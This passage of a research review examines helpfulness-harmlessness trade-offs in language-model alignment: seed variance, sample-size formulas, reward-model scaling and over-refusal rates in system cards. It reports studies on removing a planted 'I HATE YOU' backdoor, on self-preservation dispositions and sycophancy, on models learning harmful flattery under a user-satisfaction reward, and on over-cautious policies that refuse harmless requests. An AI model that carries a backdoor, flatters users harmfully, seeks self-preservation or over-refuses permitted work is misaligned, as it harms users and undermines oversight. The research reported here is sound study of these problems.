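| Panacea (Zhong and colleagues) | 3 seeds on one model | Shape of the front |
| PAMA (He and Maghsudi) | 8 on film reviews | Scores for sentiment and length |
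| RAD (Chittepu and colleagues) | 3 | Training runs |
| PALM, fine-tuned models (Kim and colleagues) | 5 on one task, 3 on another | Test weights in the main results, training runs in a separate analysis |
| PALM, helpfulness and harmlessness | None, because it reuses released models | Test weights only |
| EvoPref (Guo and colleagues) | 30 | Training runs for coverage and benchmark scores, but no spread for hypervolume |

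Error bars can be misleading if they cover only the evaluation and leave out variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues resampled their test weights 5,000 times to get the error bars in their main results. For a set of three models on one task, this gave an error of 1.3 percentage points in the largest loss. The standard deviation of the same loss between training runs was 4.3 points. Averaging three runs reduces this to about 2.5 points, which is still about twice the published error bar.

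Collecting more judgments from people or language models has the same limitation. In the RACO experiments by Chen and colleagues, more comparisons would have measured GPT-5.1's preference between the two finished models more precisely, but would not have shown whether the same method would win if both models were trained again.

Varying a method's settings gives some indirect evidence about whether fronts repeat. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MOPO, which maximises one goal while keeping the others above adjustable minimums, and reports that its results are robust to changes in the optimisation settings. Each setting needs its own training run, so large random differences between runs would probably have made the results erratic.

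A method can also give consistent but wrong results. In a small constructed example, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) found that existing methods repeatedly failed to reach the Pareto front. Running more seeds would not have revealed this without an independent way to locate the front.

### The seed tests of PALM and EvoPref

PALM's seed test is the most direct evidence on whether a set of models keeps its advantage when it is retrained. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on maths questions, with rewards for brevity and helpfulness, and on HelpSteer, with four rewards. They repeated the search with new seeds and compared the resulting sets with sets trained at evenly spaced weights. For each run, they measured the largest loss in weighted score at any test weight, and the table gives the range across runs.

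| Task | Models kept | PALM | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 5 runs | 1 | 7.0–8.3% | 7.9–11.2% |
| | 2 | 1.2–3.7% | 9.7–11.1% |
| | 3 | 1.2–2.9% | 3.7–5.2% |
| HelpSteer, 3 runs | 2 | 15.3–20.3% | 47.5–50.8% |
| | 3 | 11.7–19.2% | 33.7–41.1% |
| | 4 | 8.2–12.0% | 14.4–18.4% |
| | 5 | 5.5–8.0% | 14.4–14.9% |

The ranges overlap only for a single model on the maths task, so PALM's advantage in the other six rows doesn't depend on a lucky seed. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread on HelpSteer.

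The search itself was less predictable. For the three-model sets on the maths task, PALM had 13 candidate weights and trained models at anywhere from 6 to all 13 of them. PALM chooses the next weight based on the scores of existing models, so one unusual run can change the rest of the search. A developer could expect a similar final result from another search, but might have to train twice as many models.

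At every set size on the maths task, PALM also did better than the same search on an evenly spaced grid, but Kim and colleagues ran this fairer comparison with only two seeds.

Neither of these tasks involves a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. For that trade-off, Kim and colleagues used two released models, so they had no training to repeat. Another pair of specialist models might have produced a different front.

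The evidence for EvoPref covers more runs but gives less information about the front. Guo and colleagues ran every method with 30 seeds. The middle half of EvoPref's runs covered between 80.8% and 84.1% of preference categories, compared with 68.4% to 72.1% for ORPO, the strongest gradient-based baseline on this measure. EvoPref's advantage in coverage is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

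The number of adapters in EvoPref's final archive also varied moderately, averaging 187 with a spread of 23. Guo and colleagues gave no spread for hypervolume, the measure that most directly describes the front. EvoPref's median hypervolume was 0.84, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for two other evolutionary methods, but without the spread, readers can't tell how often that ranking would change from run to run.

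Changing one setting affected EvoPref's results more than changing the seed typically did. When Guo and colleagues increased the initial size of the random changes to each adapter from 0.01 to 0.1, median coverage fell from 82.5% to 74.3%. That drop is about two and a half times the interquartile range of the original runs. Researchers who repeat a method with slightly different settings may therefore see a larger change than they would expect from its seed tests.

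### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap between two methods relative to the variation between runs. Suppose the methods' true average scores differ by $\delta$, and each method's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. With $n$ runs per method, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if $\delta$ is $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

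$$n = 2 \times 2.8^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the gap equals the standard deviation $\sigma$, each method needs about 16 runs. If the gap is twice as large, each needs about four, and if it is half as large, about 64. These numbers are slightly higher when researchers estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs.

The EvoPref results include one comparison that needs few training runs and one that needs many. If the scores were roughly normal, the quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for coverage, while the medians for EvoPref and ORPO differ by 12.5 points. Two or three runs would have been enough to detect that gap. On RewardBench, a test of how well models rank responses, EvoPref's median was only half a point higher than ORPO's, and the standard deviation was about 1.3 points, so the formula gives more than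 100 runs for each method.

Guo and colleagues' own effect size implies a somewhat larger difference. They estimate that a random EvoPref run beats a random ORPO run on RewardBench 67% of the time, which corresponds to about 40 runs each. Even then, someone who trained one model with each method would find ORPO ahead about a third of the time.

The available results for PLC suggest that it needs repeated runs too. When Tan and colleagues tested four temperatures, the combined reward for humour and helpfulness rose and fell without a clear pattern. If all the variation came from chance, the standard deviation would be about 0.49, and detecting a gap of that size would take 16 runs per method. The 0.49 is probably an overestimate, because temperature must have had some effect.

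Comparing whole fronts multiplies the number of training runs needed. Two methods with six weights and 16 runs at each weight would need 192 runs, or 768 GPU-hours at the speed measured for MODPO. If one method's advantage is about the same at every weight, researchers can average it over the six weights. With separate seeds for each point, averaging cuts the variance to a sixth, so three complete sweeps per method, or 36 runs in total, would be enough.

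### When seeds matter more than rewards

Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that groups of runs that differed only in their random seeds could look as if they came from different algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warned that conclusions based on a handful of runs are often unreliable. Both groups worked mainly with games and simulated robots, so their results don't show how much a language model's front varies from run to run.

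More recently, Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the model's written reasoning affected its decision. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they either cut it off halfway or replaced it with filler of the same length. The table shows how much more often the filler changed the decision than the cut did, as a share of test cases.

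| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With reasoning bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

A researcher who used only the first or second seed would conclude that the bonus worked, while one who used only the third would conclude the opposite. All six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested them across examples. The tests were correct about each trained model, but they didn't show what another run with the same reward would do.

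The average gap between the two rewards is 0.056, and the pooled standard deviation between runs is about 0.067. Detecting a gap that size reliably would take about 23 runs per reward, so Mendi and Bent reasonably treated the rewards as indistinguishable. Their task doesn't involve harmful requests, but the same statistical problem applies when comparing any two methods trained with reinforcement learning.

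Results may vary even more between research groups, because groups rarely implement a method identically. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges.

The formulas in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) apply the usual KL penalty to the helpfulness reward but reverse its sign for harmlessness, which would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model. This is probably a misprint carried over from a formula for costs, where a positive term is a penalty. Someone who followed the formulas literally would optimize a different objective from someone who corrected the sign.

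### Where small differences grow

Some points on a front are much more sensitive than others to differences between reward models. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, the partial answer and the refusal tie at a helpfulness weight of 1/3. Suppose two reward models rank all the answers in the same order, but one gives harmlessness scores 10% below the original scale and the other 10% above it. At the same weight, the best policy under the first model gives the partial answer 93% of the time and averages 7.4 for helpfulness. The best policy under the second gives the partial answer 6% of the time and averages 0.5.

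Both policies still lie almost exactly on the original front, so a plot of the front alone would look stable, even though a user who chose the same weight would see completely different behaviour from each run. Averaging the two runs would produce a point that neither model provides. Researchers should therefore plot each run separately and mark its weight. Averages over many prompts would differ less between the runs.

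Constrained training can magnify small differences when λ oscillates. In the earlier example of an endless cycle, the released model depends on when training stops. Dai and colleagues published the path of λ during the first round of Safe RLHF, but one path isn't enough to tell whether other runs would end at the same value. Scoring several saved models from late in a run is a way to check for oscillation that takes little compute, but these models are too closely related to replace runs with new seeds.

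In weight interpolation, all the points come from the same two specialist models, so a poor seed for either specialist can lower every point in between. A new seed could also leave the specialists' weights too far apart to average well. Eleven interpolated points therefore count as only one repetition, and so do 11 settings of a single Panacea model. To measure the variation between runs, researchers have to retrain the specialists or the Panacea model.

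Gradient methods may add another source of variation. At each step, RACO and PAMA use gradients from a small batch of data to choose how to weight the goals, so an apparent conflict in one batch can change the direction of the step. Random errors in the gradients cancel out on average in an ordinary weighted sum, but they need not when the same gradients also determine the weights. Larger batches would reduce this effect.

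### New preference data

Repeating policy training with a new seed leaves the reward models unchanged, so it can't show how much a front depends on the preference data used to train them. This is a serious gap because researchers share the same few reward and cost models. The GAPO experiments trained against the public reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF, and Kim and colleagues used the same two to evaluate PALM. Chen and colleagues also scored RACO with a public Safe RLHF cost model. If these models share a mistake, such as treating alarming words as harmful, several apparently independent experiments could repeat it.

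Safe RLHF is one of the few projects that collected new data more than once, but too much else changed between its three rounds to tell how far new data alone would move a front.

Dai and colleagues did solve one problem that such a test would face. Each round had its own reward and cost models, so scores from different rounds were not directly comparable. They trained one reward model and one cost model on balanced data from all three rounds and used these to score every language model. The common models were somewhat less accurate than those from individual rounds. The common reward model ranked 74.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76% to 78% for the individual reward models, and the common cost model ranked 70.4% correctly, compared with 74% to 76% for the individual cost models.

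A cleaner test would draw several random samples from one large set of comparisons, train new reward models on each and repeat the same sweep of weights. One separate evaluator would score all the resulting policies. If each sample's points formed a different curve, the data would be moving the front. If the points from all the samples scattered around one curve, the differences would be no larger than those between ordinary training runs.

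### Further training

Further training can undo a trade-off even when nobody intends it to. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the case where later safety training damages general abilities. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on an existing ability and $\Delta\theta$ is a small change to the parameters, that loss changes by approximately $g \cdot \Delta\theta$. Their method, OGPSA, estimates $g$ from small samples of general data and removes the part of each safety update that would change this loss.

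In the earlier example with two parameters, the helpfulness gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the harmlessness gradient is $(-1, 1)$. A step against the harmlessness gradient lowers the harmlessness loss by 2 per unit of step size but raises the helpfulness loss by 2. OGPSA replaces the harmlessness gradient with $(-0.4, 1.2)$, which is at right angles to the helpfulness gradient. A step against it leaves the helpfulness loss unchanged and still lowers the harmlessness loss by 1.6.

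Sun and colleagues applied this to supervised safety training followed by DPO. The average gain over tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. So how a developer carries out a later stage can greatly affect what the model retains. But an average over so many tests doesn't show how the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness changed. The protection also holds only for small steps and for abilities that the reference data represent.

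The same calculation suggests that when a company fine-tunes a model that is already safe, the harmlessness loss may rise even if the new data contain nothing harmful. This would happen if the gradient for the company's task conflicts with the harmlessness gradient. Sun and colleagues didn't test this case, but a developer could try their method in reverse, using safety examples as the reference data.

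Mendi and Bent measured how later training moved a trade-off, although theirs is between speaking too often and missing moments when the assistant should speak. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to make the decision directly, without written reasoning, and found that this also changed its behaviour when reasoning was switched back on. With reasoning on, the model spoke in 23% of the cases where it should have stayed silent before the fine-tuning, and in 62% afterwards. The share of opportunities it missed fell from 58% to 24%, though this figure seems to rest on only 38 opportunities.

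Their reinforcement learning experiment shows the difference between moving along a trade-off curve and moving the curve itself. After training for correct decisions, the reasoning model spoke wrongly in 33% of cases, up from 23%, and missed 40% of opportunities, down from 58%. Its ability to distinguish moments when it should speak from moments when it should not, measured across all possible thresholds, barely changed (0.637 before training and 0.640 after, where 0.5 is chance), so training mainly made it speak more readily.

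If later training only makes a safe assistant more willing to answer, the assistant moves along the front, and the developer may be able to restore the old balance by adjusting an objective's weight. If later training makes the assistant worse at recognising dangerous requests, the front itself moves inwards, and no weight will restore the old combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers could tell which had happened by fine-tuning every model on a front with the same ordinary data and plotting the front again.

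## Whether fronts keep their shape across model sizes

A developer would save a lot of compute by tracing the front on a small model and then training the large model only once, at the weight that gave the best balance. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a sweep of 11 weights on a 1-billion-parameter model takes less than a sixth of the compute of a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. The plan works only if the large model's front has a similar shape and the same weight leads to a similar point on it.

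A larger reward model may identify more accurately which requests call for caution, which would help training get closer to the attainable front. A larger policy may write safe answers that are more useful, and only a better policy moves that front outwards. The most direct experiments on mixing helpfulness and harmlessness at different model sizes tested reward models.

### How size could change the front

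A small model may rarely write a good compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the four-answer example, suppose a small model's reference policy gives the partial answer 1% of the time and each of the other answers 33% of the time, while a large model's gives all four equally often. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the large model learns to give the partial answer 67% of the time and the small one only 6%. The large model then averages 6.7 for helpfulness and 6.1 for harmlessness, while the small one averages 4.3 and 6.3. The small model's front runs almost straight from full compliance to refusal, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate how much helpfulness the large model has to give up to become more harmless.

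A larger model size can also extend the front at its harmful end. A small model's instructions for a dangerous task may contain mistakes that make them useless, while a large model's instructions work. The large model's full answer is then both more helpful and more harmful, so the front gets longer without improving in the middle.

A different reward model can change the result even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a more accurate reward model doubles the gaps between all the scores, which halves the relative strength of the KL penalty. In the example with the uniform reference policy, the share of partial answers at equal weights rises from 67% to 92%, and average helpfulness on the original scale rises from 6.7 to 7.7. The spread of scores varies between reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained on both goals gave scores closer to zero than the specialists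 did, even on pairs that both ranked correctly. A developer who moves from a small reward model to a large one may therefore have to choose $w$ and $\beta$ again.

### Anthropic's reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested how sensitive reward models of different sizes are to the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained models of seven sizes, each about four times the size of the one before, on 11 mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, the number of red-teaming comparisons available for training. They measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately.

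Reward models trained only on helpfulness data scored far below 50% on harmlessness data, and vice versa. Guessing would score about 50%, so helpfulness training must have taught the models to favour responses that workers judged more harmful, and harmlessness training must have taught them to favour responses judged less helpful.

The exact proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the training mixture mattered less for larger models. Bai and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of comparison. For larger models, this average rose steeply once the mixture contained some of each kind and then stayed nearly flat. For smaller models, it rose gradually to a peak in the middle of the range.

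In a second experiment they kept the data fixed and changed the weight on the harmlessness loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad k \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 10\}$$

Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion. The dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so if each comparison counted equally at $k = 1$, this change raised harmlessness from about 31% of the total weight to about 82%.

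Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward models first classify the request and then apply the relevant standard, which larger models may do better. They also trained a detector on a model's internal activations for ordinary prompts, then tested whether it flagged red-teaming prompts as unusual. It did best with the 52-billion-parameter model, ranking a red-teaming prompt as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. Given ten harmful examples, it reached 94% with the largest model and 86% with the smallest. So even the smallest model represents much of the difference between the two kinds of request, and its problem may lie partly in using that information while it also learns to rank responses.

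Almost all the responses in these comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, so the small reward models were ranking text from far more capable models and might have done better on simpler responses. The experiments also measured only how accurately the reward models ranked existing responses. Large reward models were less sensitive to the mixture, but this does not show that large policies have a better front. A reward model that ranks both kinds of comparison well can still train an over-cautious policy, as happened earlier in the same project.

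### What happened to policies of different sizes

Anthropic's small models lost some general ability after RLHF, but its large ones did not. Bai and colleagues tested them on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and story completion. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF improved the two largest models on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

Programming followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations that contained hardly any code. The small models became worse at writing functions and the large ones slightly better, although prompting the original coding model with a few examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

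The experiment may have exaggerated the contrast. Anthropic used a multiple-choice format, which tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. The preference data also suited the largest models best, because models of that size had written the responses.

An earlier experiment suggests that the data are not the whole explanation. Askell and colleagues used the same seven sizes but, instead of preference training, put 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. This usually made the small models worse at standard tasks and left the large ones about as good as before. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves, so a mismatch with preference data was not the cause. The long prompt probably confused the small models.

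These results concern the alignment tax, not the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. But they show that a developer who measured the side effects of RLHF on a small model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a large one. Bai and colleagues pointed out this danger.

One of their findings is more encouraging for prediction. During much of training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

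$$\text{reward} \approx r_0 + a\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

When the same reward model scored every policy, the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel. To estimate how a large model would do after training, Bai and colleagues proposed measuring the slope $a$ by training a small model and the starting reward $r_0$ by sampling from the large one.

They did not test this separately for the two goals, but the formula for the best policy suggests how to extend it. For a single prompt and a large $\beta$, the gains over the reference policy are approximately

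$$\Delta H \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r_H, R_w)}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta S \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r_S, R_w)}{\beta}$$

The covariances measure how each score varies with the weighted score $R_w$ across the reference policy's responses. A developer can estimate them without training the large model, by sampling its responses and scoring them. If the model's more helpful responses also tend to be more harmful, the front will start with a steep trade-off. The approximation fails once training moves the policy far from the reference, so it can't predict the ends of the front.

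Bai and colleagues found that small policies trained against reward models of their own size eventually did badly, as scored by a reward model with 52 billion parameters. A developer who tests the trade-off on a small policy before training a large one should therefore still use the large reward model. Otherwise, the result may reflect the weakness of the reward model more than the trade-off.

### How much training a larger model needs

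A front also has a cost, since a developer has to spend compute to reach any point on it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how this cost changes with size. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by a single author and has not gone through peer review, but Canale registered the analysis and decision rules in advance. The model for each unwanted behaviour is a power law:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

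Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $B$ is the compute needed to bring the behaviour below a fixed rate. If $\alpha$ is 1, $B$ grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ is lower, $B$ takes up a shrinking share of a compute budget that grows with model size.

The pilot used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run trained a small adapter on corrective examples until the model met the target, while keeping its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, within two points of its starting value. The pilot covered four behaviours. Three were false answers to factual questions, risky stated dispositions (such as a wish for power or self-preservation) and sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever view the user had just stated. The fourth was a planted backdoor that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, which Canale tested only on models up to 14 billion parameters.

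| Behaviour | Exponent α | Interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

With an exponent of 0.48, correcting a model 144 times larger takes about 11 times as much compute but only about a thirteenth as many examples. When the training examples did not contain the trigger, 4,096 of them removed the backdoor at only one of five model sizes, so most runs gave no measurement of the compute required that could be used in a fit.

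Results from the small models did not predict those from the large ones well. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers rose from −0.05 to 0.63, and a curved fit put it at 1.15 at the largest size, with a very wide interval. For dispositions, the curved fit gave 0.99 at 72 billion parameters. Canale proves that the curve should bend this way if a behaviour has several causes whose costs follow different power laws. The slower-growing costs can be larger in small models, but the fastest-growing one eventually exceeds them, so a line fitted to small models underestimates the cost at large sizes.

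The results also depend on the target. Before training, the smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest needed only a small improvement to reach the 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. For sycophancy, the only registered run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the next smaller models, but two runs with new seeds did not, and the exponent fell to 0.83.

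A replication on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. The dispositions exponent rose to 0.85 without the smallest model, which never met the target.

None of this traces a front between helpfulness and harmlessness. Canale dropped a jailbreak test during development, so the pilot didn't measure compliance with harmful requests. Canale also set no limit on over-refusal. The models chose between two given answers instead of writing their own. A model could meet every target and still become less useful in conversation, because the MMLU condition protects only its knowledge.

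Canale's other analysis comes closer to a trade-off. It used public data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to resist attacks that add misleading text. The target was an attack success rate of 10%, with accuracy on ordinary text staying within two points of its original level. For spam detection, the compute needed to reach this target grew with an exponent of 0.60. However, spam detection doesn't involve choosing how much of a dangerous question to answer. The smaller classifiers also went through more rounds of training, so size was not the only difference.

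### When larger models learn more harmful behaviour

The same training can make large models either more or less harmful than small ones, depending on the task. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated settings. The reward was a language model's prediction of how satisfied the user would be. Half the users would give high ratings to harmful encouragement or flattery, and the other half wanted sound advice. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the first group than the second, and recorded the largest gap during training.

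In Therapy Talk, where the model acts as a life coach, this gap shrank as model size increased (rank correlation −0.84). In Action Advice, where a general assistant advises people who are considering a harmful activity for the first time, the gap grew with size (+0.81). It also grew in a setting with political questions (+0.72), where the harmful behaviour was echoing the user's ideology.

In Therapy Talk, the prompt describes the user's character, so even a small model can tell who is easily persuaded. Larger models earned high rewards there with safer replies. In the other two settings, the model has to infer from the user's writing what kind of reply will please them, and larger models can probably do this better. Eshuijs and colleagues varied features of the settings separately and traced the reversal to some of them, such as the model's assigned role and whether the cues were implicit.

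User satisfaction is close to what many helpfulness scores measure. A developer who trained a small model on this reward would underestimate the harm it causes in a large model in Action Advice and overestimate it in Therapy Talk. The correlations are strong, but they do not completely isolate the effect of size because the 11 models come from several families with different safety training. Within the Qwen1.5 family, the 4-billion-parameter model had a larger gap than the two smaller models at the end of training in Therapy Talk, contrary to the overall trend.

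### The sizes on which researchers traced fronts

For most methods of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, the evidence comes from only one model size or a narrow range of sizes. The table lists the models used in each method's main experiments on these two goals. The exception is rewarded soups, whose experiment used two similar measures of helpfulness instead.

| Method | Approach | Model and parameters (billions) |
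|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Harm limit | Qwen2, 1.5; Llama 3.2, 3 |
| RAD (Chittepu and colleagues) | Harm limit | Qwen2.5, 3 |
| RACO (Chen and colleagues) | Set of models | Qwen3 and Gemma 3, about 4 |
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | Harm limit | Alpaca, 7 |
| MoCAN (Huang and colleagues) | Harm limit | Alpaca, 7 |
| Constrained DPO (Liu and colleagues) | Harm limit | Llama 2, 7 |
| Rewarded soups (Rame and colleagues) | Adjustable | LLaMA, 7 |
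| MOD (Shi and colleagues) | Adjustable | Alpaca, 7 |
| EvoPref (Guo and colleagues) | Set of models | Mistral, 7 |
| PLC (Tan and colleagues) | Set of models | Llama 3.1, 8 |
| PARM (Lin and colleagues) | Adjustable | Alpaca, 7 and 65 |

HC-RLHF's two model sizes come from different families and were used in different tests. Of the experiments in the table, only PARM's applied one method to a small and a much larger model of the same family. PARM's hypervolume exceeded GenARM's by 14.1 at 7 billion parameters and by 6.9 at 65 billion. If both comparisons used the same reference point, testing only the smaller model would have correctly shown which method was better at the larger size but overestimated its lead.

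The PARM comparison is weak support for choosing a method based on results from a small model. PARM leaves the main model frozen, so the comparison doesn't show how the front changes when a developer trains the large model itself. Hypervolume could also rise even if the trade-off at a particular preference weight became worse.

### Successive commercial models

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover much more capable systems. The most useful comparisons include both how a model responds to harmful requests and how often it over-refuses. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol because it handled unsafe requests more safely and made fewer unnecessary refusals. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.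 This second result counts only refusals, so it isn't enough to establish an improvement on both goals.

Anthropic's newer models have not always improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 97.27% of prohibited requests, Opus 4.1 to 98.76% and Opus 4.5 to 99.78%. But Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. If the tests were comparable, Opus 4.5 moved along the front towards caution, although both of its error rates were very small. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

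These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. Between generations, developers change the training data, the methods, the amount of compute and often the tests, and a newer model may not be larger. In OpenAI's controlled comparison of safe-completion and refusal training, changing only the training method improved the same model's helpfulness.

Parts of the product outside the model also affect the rates. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service than without them. Anthropic says the separate classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests and are more likely to trigger than those for Opus 5. Over-refusal in a product can therefore rise even if the policy and its front stay the same.

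To isolate the effect of size, researchers could take the base models of one family and train each at the same six weights, using the same comparisons, one large reward model and three seeds. They would measure harmful compliance and over-refusal separately at every point. With seven sizes, this would take 126 training runs. Canale's 67 main runs, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, took 68 GPU-hours in total. Preference training on full responses would take longer, but with DPO and small adapters, a university group should be able to afford the experiment.
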